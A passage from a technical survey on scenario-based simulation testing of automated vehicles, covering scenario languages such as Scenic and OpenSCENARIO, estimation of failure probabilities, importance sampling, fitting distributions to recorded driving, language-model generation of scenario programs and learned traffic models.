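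In the overtaking scenario, suppose again that the ego is the slow car. The modifier `speed(v_slow)` requires it to hold its speed throughout. If it brakes sensibly when the other car cuts in, the scenario rejects the trace for violating this constraint. The scenario also rejects the trace if the cars collide before the fast one is 5 m ahead in the ego's lane. A report that covers only accepted traces would therefore omit both the sensible braking and the crash.

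An author can avoid much of this by restricting only what the test can control. Here, the author would set the ego's speed `at: start` and drop the upper limit on the final gap. Testers also need to look at the rejected runs. If 40 of 100 runs fall outside the scenario and four of those 40 contain collisions, a failure rate based on the other 60 leaves out all four.

An ego can also keep the scenario from playing out without violating anything. If a phase waits for an event that never occurs, ASAM's semantics may accept a trace in which nothing further happens. Where that isn't acceptable, ASAM suggests setting an upper time limit. The XML format doesn't define rejected traces, so testers have to notice for themselves when a trigger never fires, as with the parked car that waits for the ego.

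Neither RoadLogic nor OSC2Runner has been demonstrated with an uncooperative ego. In RoadLogic's experiments, planners drove all the vehicles, including the ego, towards the waypoints in the plan. In OSC2Runner's demonstration, the ego's actions were scripted.

GeoScenario's *Scenario Orchestration* describes a format that builds this limit into its rules. The format treats the driving system as a black box. The ego can set off a trigger, but the resulting action can only affect other agents or the scenario itself. The file may give the ego only a starting state and a destination.

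The format's successor, WISE Lab's *GeoScenario2* (2026), is also based on XML and builds on OpenStreetMap's map format. BSI Flex 1889, from the British Standards Institution, describes abstract scenarios in structured natural language that regulators and engineers can read without learning to program. Someone still has to translate the sentences into a form that a simulator can run and decide how often each variant should occur.

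### Running Scenic programs with Autoware

Much existing test software accepts only OpenSCENARIO, so engineers who want Scenic's distributions may have to connect Scenic to it themselves. For example, Autoware's usual test tool, Scenario Simulator v2, reads OpenSCENARIO XML 1.2. *VAST* describes adding an interpreter for Scenic 3.0 alongside the existing one.

Scenic can't read Lanelet2, the map format Autoware uses, so the researchers wrote a converter that turns these maps into Scenic regions such as roads, junctions and crossings, with a direction of traffic for every lane. Scenario writers can then write `require npc in intersection` as they would for any other map.

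In VAST, the simulator AWSIM advances only when Scenic sends the next set of actions, which keeps the two synchronized. Scenic sets only the ego vehicle's start and destination, and Autoware controls the driving between them. Autoware's planning isn't fully deterministic, so the same scene can still lead to different runs.

The researchers tested the connection at a junction where buildings hid crossing traffic. They counted a run as an edge case if the two vehicles passed the same point less than two seconds apart, or if at some moment they were less than three seconds from colliding at their current speeds and directions. One Scenic program placed the crossing car anywhere on its approach road and released it after a random delay, which produced 10 edge cases in 25 runs. A second program placed the car near the junction and released it when the ego came close, which produced 20 in 25. The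 average time to find an edge case fell from 260 seconds with the first program to 110 with the second.

In six of the 25 runs of the first program, the crossing car didn't get far enough through the junction for the researchers to measure the time between the vehicles. The release rule in the second program largely solved this, but it also raised the crossing car's average speed from 7.5 to 11.5 m/s. The increase from 40% to 80% therefore shows only that the second program is better at producing close encounters.

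A second experiment used the same distribution of scenarios to compare two versions of the ego. One relied on its own sensors, while the other also received the positions of hidden vehicles from a simulated roadside system. A crossing car ran the red light every time. There were 39 collisions in 50 runs without the roadside data and 20 in 50 with it. The data came straight from the simulator, without delays or errors, so a real system would probably help less.

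The other cars contributed to many of the remaining collisions because their Scenic program never made them give way. In several runs, the ego slowed down for a distant car that the roadside system had reported, and a nearer car then drove into the ego's side. To find out how many of these crashes Autoware could be responsible for, the researchers would need to rerun the scenes with crossing drivers who react.

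## Where the scenarios and their probabilities come from

The crossing drivers in VAST never gave way because nobody had programmed them to. Every scenario program contains choices like this about structure (which agents take part and what they do), as well as choices about numbers, such as speeds, distances and how often a driver makes a mistake. Structure and numbers often come from different sources. A police report may describe a left turn across oncoming traffic without giving either car's speed, so whoever turns it into a program has to find the speeds elsewhere or invent them.

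### Experts, crash reports, regulations and recordings

Most of the Scenic programs described so far came from researchers who knew, or guessed, which situations would be difficult. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of bumper-to-bumper traffic. The programmer picks a distribution for the distance between cars and makes every three-lane road in a city equally likely, although real traffic jams are more common on some roads than others. Fremont and colleagues say they want distributions that produce interesting inputs for training and testing, so a situation that is rare on real roads can appear in every generated scene.

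Crash reports contain situations that an expert might never think of. California collects reports of crashes involving autonomous vehicles, and the US road safety agency NHTSA has a database of more than 2,500 investigated crashes. But these sources leave out situations that ended without a crash. If they contain 50 crashes during left turns and 10 during lane changes, left turns may be more dangerous or just more common.

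Regulations are a third source. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, describes three types of motorway scenario. In a cut-in, another car moves into the ego's lane. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower car. In the third type, the car ahead brakes. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) point out in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that the regulation doesn't explain its choice of parameters for these scenarios.

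Recorded driving can supply both the structure of scenarios and their probabilities. De Gelder and Op den Camp used highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the ego in turn. They tagged activities such as braking and changing lanes, then searched for combinations of tags that matched the regulation's scenarios. They found 2,992 cut-ins, 3,069 cut-outs and 20,351 cases of a braking car ahead. None of the recordings contained a collision or near-collision, so they can be used to estimate how often cars cut in, but not how often a cut-in leads to either.

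### How far the failure rate depends on the numbers

Let x stand for a scenario's parameter values, p(x) for their probability density, and R(x) for the result of the run, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The failure probability is

P(failure) = ∫ R(x) p(x) dx,

which adds up the probability of all the parameter values at which the ego fails. The ego and the simulator determine R, while p comes from whoever wrote the scenario.

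Suppose an ego fails in a cut-in whenever the other car leaves a gap of less than 8 m. R is then fixed, and only the distribution of gaps is open:

| Assumed distribution of the gap | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 5 to 30 m | 12% |
| Normal, mean 20 m, standard deviation 5 m | 0.8% |
| Normal, mean 18 m, standard deviation 5 m | 2.3% |
| Normal, mean 20 m, standard deviation 6 m | 2.3% |

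The uniform range, which an engineer might pick for convenience, gives a failure rate about 15 times as high as the first normal distribution. Either moving the mean by 2 m or adding 1 m to the standard deviation nearly triples the rate. Errors of this size are easy to make. For example, the mean gap could differ by 2 m depending on whether the engineer measures it when the other car starts to move sideways or when it crosses the lane marking.

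Where no data exist, engineers can at least vary the uncertain numbers and see which ones matter. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) estimated some parameters of its safety model from driving data and varied the others within plausible ranges. Safety depended heavily on the failure rate of the driving policy and hardly at all on how long the vehicle took to notice a hazard it had at first overlooked. Such a result shows where better data would be worth collecting, but it holds only within the ranges judged plausible. According to the study, traffic density and driving behaviour also change over the years, so even a well-measured distribution goes out of date.

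### Drawing dangerous cases on purpose

If failures are rare, sampling directly from p is inefficient because most runs don't fail. With the first normal distribution in the table, 1,000 runs produce about eight failures. The estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 0.29 percentage points, more than a third of the rate.

Importance sampling instead draws the values from another density, q, in which dangerous cases are more common, and gives each run a weight:

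P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σₖ R(xₖ) p(xₖ) / q(xₖ),

where x₁ to x_N are the values drawn from q. If q makes a case ten times as likely as p does, each run of that case counts as a tenth of a run.

Suppose the tester draws gaps uniformly from 0 to 30 m, so q is 1/30 everywhere in that range. About 267 of 1,000 runs now fail. At a gap of 7 m, the normal density is about 0.0027, so a failure there has a weight of 0.0027 × 30, or about 0.08. The weighted estimate is still 0.82% on average, but its standard error falls to about 0.07 percentage points. Direct sampling would need nearly 16,000 runs to be as precise.

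The tester can also reuse the stored runs. For a mean gap of 18 m, recalculating the weights with the new p gives about 2.3% without further simulation.

The method works only if q can produce every failure that p allows. If the tester had drawn gaps only from 5 to 30 m, the runs would have missed gaps below 5 m, which have a probability of 0.13% under the normal distribution. With more runs, the estimate would then approach 0.68% instead of 0.82%.

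In practice, nobody knows in advance which values lead to failures. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, first ran 10,000 simulations of cut-ins with values drawn from p. They picked the most critical runs, judged by the shortest time to collision, built q around them and ran another 10,000 simulations with values drawn from q. They preferred a q with wide tails, because a q that is far too small where failures occur can make the estimate erratic or biased. Errors in p still affect the estimate, because the weights correct only for the choice of q.

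### Fitting distributions to recorded driving

To estimate p from recordings, engineers must first reduce each recorded manoeuvre to a few parameters, and this step alone can change the test results. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated manoeuvres from highD twice, once with the other vehicles' recorded movements and once with a simplified version of them, and checked whether the ego failed in the same cases. Because the recorded manoeuvres were harmless, they repeated each one with ten starting distances, from 2 seconds of travel time down to 0.2 seconds. They used four driver models for the ego.

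A parameterization similar to the regulation's assumes that a car cutting in keeps a constant speed. Adding the car's average acceleration as a parameter brought the results closer to those from the recorded movements. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally produced false alarms, because the ego vehicle had less time to react. For braking cars, a description like the regulation's, with two speeds and an average deceleration, missed many failures that occurred with the recorded speeds. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters.

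Once the parameters are chosen, a common way to estimate their density is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every recorded case and averages the bumps. For a single parameter,

p(x) = (1/(N h)) × Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where x₁ to x_N are the recorded values, K is usually the normal curve, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. To draw a new value, a program picks one of the recorded cases at random and adds normal noise with standard deviation h. Engineers often choose h by leaving out each case in turn and checking how probable it is under the density built from the others.

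This smoothing spreads the data out. If real gaps have a standard deviation of 5 m, the fitted density has a standard deviation of √(25 + h²) m on average. In the cut-in example, this raises the failure probability from 0.8% to 1.3% with h = 2 m, and to 2.0% with h = 3 m. Smaller datasets usually lead to a larger h, so too little data can make the ego look more dangerous than it is.

Dependence between parameters also affects the result. Suppose that 10% of cut-ins have a short gap, 10% have a high closing speed, and the ego fails only when both occur together. If the two are independent, the ego fails in 1% of cut-ins. But drivers may avoid cutting in closely when they are much slower than the car behind. If only 1% of short-gap cut-ins have a high closing speed, the ego fails in 0.1% of all cut-ins.

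*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such assumptions matter. Its data came from 20 people who drove a set route, mostly on motorways, for 63 hours in total, and included 1,150 cases of a braking car ahead and 289 cut-ins. Each braking case had 53 parameters: the car's acceleration at 50 moments, the duration, the initial speed and the time gap. That is far too many to estimate a probability density reliably, so the study used singular value decomposition, which finds the combinations of parameters that account for most of the variation. Four combinations accounted for 90% of it.

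They then compared generated scenarios with recorded ones that they had kept out of the fitting. Their score measures how far the generated cases would have to move to match the recorded ones, with a penalty for copying the training data, so lower is better:

| Method | Braking car ahead | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, dependent parameters | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Kernel density, independent parameters | 0.99 | 1.28 |
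| Normal distribution, dependent parameters | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Conventional parameters, best result | 2.31 | 1.67 |

Modelling dependence helped for the braking cases but not for the 289 cut-ins. Independence is a milder assumption here than for raw speeds and gaps, because the decomposition has removed the linear correlations. Choosing the parameters from the data gave the largest improvement. The conventional alternative described the braking car with four parameters and assumed that its speed followed a sine curve.

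A distribution's fit score measures its overall similarity to the data, whereas the failure rate depends mostly on rare cases at the edges of the distribution. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp compared kernel density estimation with normalizing flows, which use a neural network to reshape a normal distribution to match the data. They fitted both to 2,916 cut-ins from highD, described by the two cars' speeds, the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and the starting distance. When fitted to more than 30% of the data, the flows gave clearly higher probability to held-out cut-ins than the kernel estimate did. But with the same driver model controlling the ego vehicle, the kernel estimate led to a collision probability about 40 times as high as the flows did.

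Nobody knows which method's collision estimate is closer to the truth. The kernel method did better on the most extreme unseen cut-ins when it had 40% of the data or less, and the two methods did about equally well with more data. Both estimates fell as the researchers added data. A single figure from either method would not have shown this uncertainty, which is far larger than the random variation between simulation runs.

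Familiar formulas can fail badly at the edges too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, used recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. A neural network predicted the mean and standard deviation of each vehicle's next acceleration. The researchers then counted how often the real acceleration was more than five predicted standard deviations from the mean. On average, this happened about 71,000 times as often as a normal distribution implied. They propose a shifted power law instead, in which the probability of a deviation larger than s standard deviations is

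P(deviation > s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k),

where a is positive, k is negative, and both come from the data. The observed frequency of deviations beyond five standard deviations was on average 0.88 times the power law's prediction. In a traffic simulator, the power law also produced crash rates in line with real statistics.

The factor of 71,000 probably exaggerates how badly normal distributions do. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values five or more standard deviations from the mean. But the formula gives about 21% with the a and k that Chen and colleagues fitted to MicroSimACC, one of their datasets. The network's predicted standard deviations must have been too small for that dataset, and a normal distribution with a more realistic spread would have come closer.

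A fitted distribution can't make up for events missing from the data. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues warn that if the recordings contain no emergency braking or reckless cut-ins, their method is unlikely to generate any, even with importance sampling. The fitted density for such events is almost zero, so any that importance sampling did produce would get a weight of almost zero.

Engineers sometimes remove cases deliberately. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) fits each scenario's distribution to human driving but excludes parameter values at which a collision is unavoidable. This makes the test fairer to the driving software but lowers the measured failure rate. If 1% of cut-ins are unavoidable collisions and the ego fails in 2% of the others, the measured rate is 2%, although passengers would experience failures in about 3%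 of all cut-ins.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of turning a written crash description into a scenario program. The program may fail to run, show a different crash from the one described, or show the right crash with meaningless probabilities.

*Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write Scenic programs from English descriptions. Elmaaroufi, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*, then built a system, now known as ScenicNL, to write Scenic programs from more than 500 Californian reports of crashes involving autonomous vehicles. A language model simulates a debate among three crash experts about which objects matter. The model also lists the details missing from the report, and the simulated experts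 agree on a value or a distribution for each. The model then writes the program in parts. The Scenic compiler checks each part, and the system returns any errors to the model for correction.

With ScenicNL, 90% of the generated programs had valid syntax, compared with 0 to 26% for simpler prompting methods. One reason for the low rates was that fewer than 30 Scenic programs were publicly available, so the models had been trained on very little Scenic code. ScenicNL took about 110 seconds per program, whereas most of the simpler methods took a few seconds or less.

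Whether a program had valid syntax had little to do with how faithfully it represented the report. Scenic experts rated ScenicNL's programs 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy, while a simple method that retrieved relevant material for the prompt scored 3.9, although only 1% of its programs had valid syntax. The experts rated only programs for easy reports, in which a single road user was moving. Elmaaroufi and colleagues found that most reports with two moving road users needed maps that CARLA lacked, and that harder reports required the model to break manoeuvres such as overtaking into smaller steps.

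The newer *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes its scenarios mainly from regulations, using 123 descriptions drawn from UN vehicle regulations, NHTSA crash types and a CARLA driving competition. The system writes the road layout first, then the ego vehicle, the other road users and the ending conditions, and gives the language model all the earlier code at each step. About 76% of its programs compiled, compared with 30% for a rival approach that assembles stored pieces of code and 16% for one that writes the whole program at once. On the paper's measure of "framework accuracy", the system scored 58% and both rivals about 11%. The 76% can't be compared directly with ScenicNL's rate, because the two systems were tested with different texts and models.

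For some uses, a person can correct a generated program. *ScenicRules* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a Scenic program from a collision report in about 30 seconds and that the program typically needs only minor changes. Other systems write OpenSCENARIO files, but Gamage and Gamage point out that these files need a compiler that can run them.

### Checking a program against the crash report

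*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, from February 2026, avoids most syntax errors by using a fixed template, rather than the language model, to write the Scenic code. GPT-4o mini reads a crash report's summary and sketch and the relevant traffic rules, then fills in a form with the weather, time of day, road, vehicles, and traffic rules that someone broke. The model checks its entries against the report, and the template turns the form into a Scenic program. The pipeline extends TARGET, an earlier system that built scenarios from traffic rules alone.

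The researchers filled in 50 of the forms by hand and compared them with the model's versions. The model's entries were correct in 100% of cases for the weather, time and road, 98% for the broken rules and 97% for the vehicles. The errors came mostly from vague legal wording and unclear arrows in police sketches. The check covers only details that the form has a field for, so leaving out any other detail doesn't count as an error.

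The researchers then generated 2,000 variations of each scenario and chose 20 examples for two assessors, who compared them with the original reports. For one of the straight-road scenarios and one of the junctions, more than 80% of the ratings were "match", the highest of four grades. The paper describes the assessors' agreement as high but gives no statistic for it. In a separate count of broken traffic rules in six scenarios, the assessors disagreed about two.

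### Where generated programs get their numbers

A program can match its report in every detail and still contain invented probabilities. ScenicNL's program for a collision with a cyclist includes the line `BIKE_SPEED = Normal(10, 1)`. This sets the average speed at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and puts about 95% of speeds between 29 and 43 km/h. These speeds are fast for a cyclist in a city.

The standard deviation is also a problem. ScenicNL lets the model use it to express confidence, so the 1 m/s describes the model's uncertainty about one cyclist's speed, but a failure rate on real roads depends on how much speeds vary between cyclists. A video of the crash could nearly eliminate the uncertainty about that cyclist's speed, but other cyclists would still ride at very different speeds.

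The February 2026 pipeline takes its numbers from the template. The form has no field for speed, so the template sets it to 10 m/s and varies it from 8 to 12 m/s. Cars start 15 to 20 m away. "Daytime" becomes noon, and "nighttime" becomes 10 pm. If the report doesn't make clear which way the other vehicle was heading, the template has it come from the opposite direction, because that is the most dangerous case. The ranges are also external parameters, so VerifAI's sampler chooses the values within them.

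In one of the pipeline's cases, a driver fell asleep, drifted across the centre line and hit an oncoming car, whose driver went to hospital by helicopter. The summary gives no speeds, so even a more capable language model could not find them by reading it more carefully. With the template's default, each car would be travelling at about 36 km/h, and the real crash may well have been faster.

Invented ranges do less harm when the aim is only to find failures. *LeGEND* (2024) uses one language model to turn an accident report into a sequence of interactions and another to turn that sequence into a logical scenario, which it then searches for critical cases. The search needs no probabilities, but it does need ranges and can't find failures outside those ranges.

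To estimate a failure rate, engineers could fill the gaps with measured distributions. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) combines crash databases with recordings of everyday driving, including more than two million turns. It suggests using the recorded distributions where crash records lack information such as speed and sideways acceleration in a turn. But the drivers in crash reports may have been going faster than most, in which case speeds from everyday turns would make the reconstructed crashes milder than the real ones.

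## How much of an open world a scenario program can represent

Measured speeds and gaps can improve the numbers in a scenario program, but they can't add a kind of event that the program leaves out. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in front of the ego vehicle. If none of the test programs contains a mattress or anything like it, the event has probability zero, and no number of simulated runs will include it. The language may be unable to express the event, or the simulator may be unable to run it. The author may also not have thought of it, in which case a better language or simulator won't help.

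### Limits of the library, the simulator and the language

The Scenic language itself defines neither mattresses nor cars. Cars come from a world model, and users can add classes of their own. According to Scenic's *Scenic Fundamentals*, a user can load an object's shape from a mesh file and give the object any property, even one that Scenic itself doesn't use. OpenSCENARIO's constraint language can also be extended. ASAM supplies a minimal set of actors and actions, and users can create new ones. Users can therefore add a missing object type to a library without changing the language.

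Simulators are harder to extend. Each one offers its own set of actions, and an agent can do only what these allow. For example, Scenic's small built-in physics simulator gained support for moving pedestrians only in version 3.1.0, according to Scenic's release notes. Before that, a jaywalker could cross the road in CARLA but not in the built-in simulator.

Scenic also doesn't model physics, so if the simulator treats the mattress as a rigid block, no Scenic statement can make it fold under the bumper. The program can't directly correct the mattress's motion either. The `override` statement can replace an object's behaviour during a run, but only actions can change its position or speed.

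The language limits how a program can vary the number of objects. A loop can create three pedestrians but not a random number of them, because loops outside behaviours can't depend on random values. The release notes for version 3.1.0 list no change to this rule. Vin and colleagues wrote a separate version of their program for each number of toys they placed on a robot vacuum's floor.

A script can choose among such versions at random, but the result may differ from that of a single program with a random number of objects. Suppose an author wants 2 pedestrians in half the scenes and 10 in the other half, and that 90% of the 2-pedestrian scenes meet the requirements but only 30% of the 10-pedestrian scenes do. If one program could draw the number of pedestrians, rejecting the scenes that fail would reduce the share with 10 pedestrians to 25%. A script that takes the same number of finished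 scenes from each version keeps that share at 50%.

Authors can also use a `compose` block, which combines whole scenarios and may branch on random values. It could pick a scenario with two pedestrians or one with ten, or add cars during the run. Fremont and colleagues advise requiring that a new car start out of the ego's sight, because otherwise it appears out of nowhere.

A scenario program also leaves out events that nobody thought to write. Database researchers call the underlying problem the closed-world assumption. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (Grohe and Lindner, 2018) explains that a conventional probabilistic database treats any fact it doesn't list as impossible, when the fact may only be unlikely. It proposes giving unlisted facts a small positive probability instead. This works for a database because an unlisted fact is still a combination of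 known relations and possible values. A simulator can't treat unlisted events the same way, because someone has to specify an event before the simulator can run it.

Recordings can reveal some of the situations that test programs omit. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) describes how to check whether a labelled recording matches a Scenic program. At each moment, the recorded movement must be one that the program allows. A recording that matches none of the test programs suggests that they omit a situation. But the labels cover only features such as positions, orientations and lanes, so the check would still miss an unlabelled object such as a mattress.

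### Languages for an unknown number of objects

Some probabilistic languages allow more uncertainty about what exists. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Bayesian Logic (BLOG), a language for worlds with an unknown and possibly unlimited number of objects. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) explains that BLOG drops the common assumptions that the model lists all objects in advance and that different names always refer to different objects.

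Ferris's slides on *BLOG* illustrate both with an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again, and gets the colour wrong 20% of the time. The task is to infer how many balls the urn holds and whether the same one was drawn twice.

Suppose the urn holds two balls and both draws look blue. Two looks at the same ball agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while looks at different balls agree with probability 0.5. The probability that both draws were of the same ball rises from 50% to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.25), or about 58%. When the number of balls is unknown, the program must repeat this calculation for every possible number and weight the results.

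In *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, the number of balls follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, so it has no upper limit. If the balls were pedestrians, a set of Scenic programs covering 0 to 12 pedestrians would leave out about 0.9% of cases.

Which properties an object has can also depend on its type. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, give the example of a radar contact that may be a helicopter or an aeroplane. Only a helicopter has a rotor length, which affects the radar signal.

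This generality makes it slow to reason backwards from evidence. BLOG's default method changes one variable at a time and draws the new value without considering the evidence it has to explain. If many values are possible at the outset, most of them fit the evidence badly, and the method rejects them. Arora and colleagues developed a method that uses the evidence when drawing values, which made several test cases much faster. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) presents a method that adds a limited number of unnamed individuals to the known ones. The structure of the formulas determines how many are needed.

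Scenic needs less of this machinery because its users want to generate new scenes, whereas BLOG users typically want to infer from sensor data which objects were present. Scenic places the objects in each scene itself, so their identities are known. The ego's perception software has to work out whether a car that emerges from behind a lorry is the one that disappeared there. A random number of objects would be useful in Scenic, but uncertainty about identity mostly belongs in the system under test.

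Open-universe languages don't solve the mattress problem either. A BLOG program about aircraft and radar blips can produce forty aircraft, but it can't produce a weather balloon unless its author included balloons.

### When other people adapt to the ego

Even a scenario with the right objects can have the wrong probabilities, because people may treat an automated car differently from a human driver. The formula for the failure probability in the previous section used a density p(x) for the scenario's parameters. If people adapt, the density depends on the ego's driving policy g:

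P(failure) = ∫ R(x) p_g(x) dx.

Recordings of ordinary traffic show how people behave around human drivers, which may differ from how they behave around an autonomous car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of one car in 1,000, and the ego fails to stop in time in 1% of these cases. The estimated failure rate is then one in 100,000. If people learn that the ego always gives way and step out five times as often, the rate rises to one in 20,000, although the software hasn't changed. If they also step out at shorter distances, the 1% rises too. People could also become more cautious, for example if drivers leave more room around a visibly automated car. More recordings of human-driven traffic would measure behaviour around human drivers more precisely, but they wouldn't show how it changes around the ego.

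A Scenic behaviour can represent a pedestrian who reacts to the ego within a run, but it can't predict how pedestrians' habits will change over the next year, so engineers have to update its parameters after deployment. Seshia and colleagues recommend updating the environment model with data collected from real and simulated environments, both before and during operation.

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines an environment assumption as a non-empty set of strategies, each specifying how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The environment must also be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does. "The other car will cross within ten seconds" does not qualify if the ego vehicle can block that car.

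### Two cars at a four-way stop

Suppose the ego and another car reach a four-way stop at the same time, and each keeps waiting for the other to go. They stay well apart, so the run violates no rule about distance. Testers will notice the problem only if the safety specification also requires progress, such as "the ego eventually crosses the junction". Because a simulation has to end, they also have to set a time limit, such as 60 seconds.

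A scripted car can't produce this standoff. If the script makes it cross after 4 seconds, an ego that always waits for others will pass every test. An author could script the car never to move, but that would represent a broken-down car. It wouldn't respond if the ego crept forward to show that it was about to go, so the test couldn't show whether creeping helps.

Programs in which both cars react can also produce failures that are less obvious than two cars waiting forever. Suppose the ego goes after 3 seconds if the other car hasn't moved, and the other driver does the same after a time drawn uniformly from between 2 and 6 seconds. Each needs half a second to notice that the other has started. In a quarter of the encounters, the other driver's time is between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, so both set off, see each other, brake and start waiting again.

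What happens after a clash depends on how often the program draws a value for the other driver's patience. If it draws the value only once, a quarter of the encounters never end, because the two cars keep repeating the same clash. If it draws a new value after each clash, the probability of four clashes in a row is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%.

Reaction time also affects how often the cars clash. If each car detected the other's movement within 0.1 seconds, the first clash would occur in only 5% of encounters. Scenic's agents react within one simulation step by default, so a scenario without a programmed delay may make this hazard look much rarer than it is.

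### Traffic models learned from recordings

Whoever wrote the four-way stop scenario had to guess how long people wait, but a learned traffic model gets such behaviour from data. Engineers typically train a neural network to predict each road user's next movement from the road layout and everyone's recent movements. They then feed its predictions back in as input, so it produces traffic step by step.

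The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark from the robotaxi company Waymo, tests how realistic simulated traffic is. A model gets the beginning of a recorded scene and simulates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. According to *ECoSim* (2026), it has to produce 32 different continuations. The benchmark then uses these to estimate how likely the real continuation was.

That likelihood can't be calculated exactly for so many road users, so the benchmark uses histograms of separate features. In simplified form, if 8 of the 32 continuations put a car's speed in the same narrow band as the recording, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of 0.25. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) groups the features into movement (speed, acceleration and turning), interaction (time to collision, distance to the nearest object and collisions)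 and position relative to the road. A weighted average gives a realism score from 0 to 1. Collisions get extra weight because they matter most for safety, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) tested SUMO, a traffic simulator whose drivers follow explicit rules. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested networks that learn by driving among copies of themselves, and compared them with SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers:

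| Model | Source of its behaviour | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Rules written by engineers | 0.653 |
| Self-play | Trial and error | 0.68 |
| Regularised self-play | Trial and error plus a little human data | 0.725 |
| SMART-tiny CLSFT | 52 days of human driving | 0.755 |

Small differences in scores between studies mean little. SUMO's score comes from the 2024 version of the benchmark, and the 2025 version also counts cars that run red lights. To compare older models, *RLFTSim* (2026) had to give them full marks for this new component.

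A high score also doesn't make a model suitable for safety tests. SMART scored highest in the self-play study, although it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks than the self-play models. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the benchmark evaluates only selected road users, mainly those with long enough recordings. That paper therefore also measures how often any moving road user crashes, leaves the road or breaks traffic rules. *RLFTSim* trains its model directly on the benchmark score, so a better score after training is weaker evidence that the model is realistic in ways the score doesn't measure.

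Rare events are the main difficulty. An event that occurs once in 10,000 scenes will almost never appear in 32 continuations, so a model can get its frequency badly wrong with little effect on its score. The 8-second limit also excludes slow failures. Two cars that will wait for each other for a minute at a four-way stop look the same for those 8 seconds as two cars that are about to resolve who goes first.

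Learned models can include behaviour that no programmer thought of, as long as it occurs in the recordings or the network generalises to it, but nobody can tell what a learned model will do by reading it. A reviewer who thinks a driver's patience should range from 2 to 10 seconds can change one line of a Scenic program. With a neural network, the reviewer would have to run it many times to find out how long its drivers wait, then change the data or the training to correct it. The probabilities that the network assigns to movements result from training, so nobody chose them and they are hard to justify individually. A rule-based simulator such as SUMO is still easier to interpret and scale than a learned model, and it needs less computation.

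Training on recordings doesn't solve the problem of adaptation either. If the recordings show people only among human drivers, they contain no evidence of how people will respond to the ego vehicle.

Generative world models replace the simulator as well as the other drivers. They learn from driving videos to predict what the ego's cameras will record next, given its actions. They can produce more realistic images than hand-built 3D scenes, and situations for which no simulator has the right objects. But checking a rule such as "always more than 5 m from the other car" requires the distance between the cars, and a generated video doesn't come with true positions. If another network estimates them from the images, its errors affect the verdict. A generated car may also change shape or disappear after passing behind a lorry, and then it isn't clear what the ego should have done.

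In 2022, Fremont and colleagues similarly contrasted Scenic with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. These networks need training data and make it hard to control exactly what an image contains, whereas a Scenic program specifies those contents explicitly.

### A program for the situation, a network for the drivers

Hybrids are meant to combine the program's control with the network's realism. Vin and colleagues note that Scenic behaviours can contain arbitrary Python code, so a behaviour could call a learned model at every step to get a car's next action. The program would set the junction, the weather and the starting positions, and the network would control the driving. Scenic already supports a simple version without learning, in which a program hands a car over to CARLA's own traffic software and sets the car's target speed or the percentage of traffic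 lights it ignores.

In such a hybrid, the program still sets the probabilities of the starting scenes, but the network sets those of the agents' actions. This makes rare behaviour hard to test. Suppose a learned driver runs a red light once in 1,000 approaches, and the author wants a red-light runner in every test. With a `require` statement, each accepted run takes about 1,000 simulations, or nearly 17 hours at a minute each. The author could instead program the red-light runner and leave the other cars to the network. This is fast, but the other cars then have to react to a situation that may be nearly absent from the network's training data.

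Researchers have also made the networks themselves easier to steer. *ECoSim* accepts a sketch, a text instruction or a latent code (a list of numbers that summarises a way of driving). The researchers tested how well the model follows instructions by using ones derived from what the road users really did. This shows that it can carry out a realistic instruction, but not that it can make an unusual one look realistic. For rare situations, they took instructions from other road users in similar surroundings. *RLFTSim* rewards its agents for both realism and reaching given goals, and a single setting determines how much each counts. A tester who gives more weight to the goals should expect less natural driving.

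### Assumptions that the system checks for itself

Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may never be able to list everything that matters in the environment. They propose a method called introspective environment modelling, which starts from the system. Engineers look for an assumption A about the environment such that

if A holds throughout a run, the system satisfies Φ in that run,

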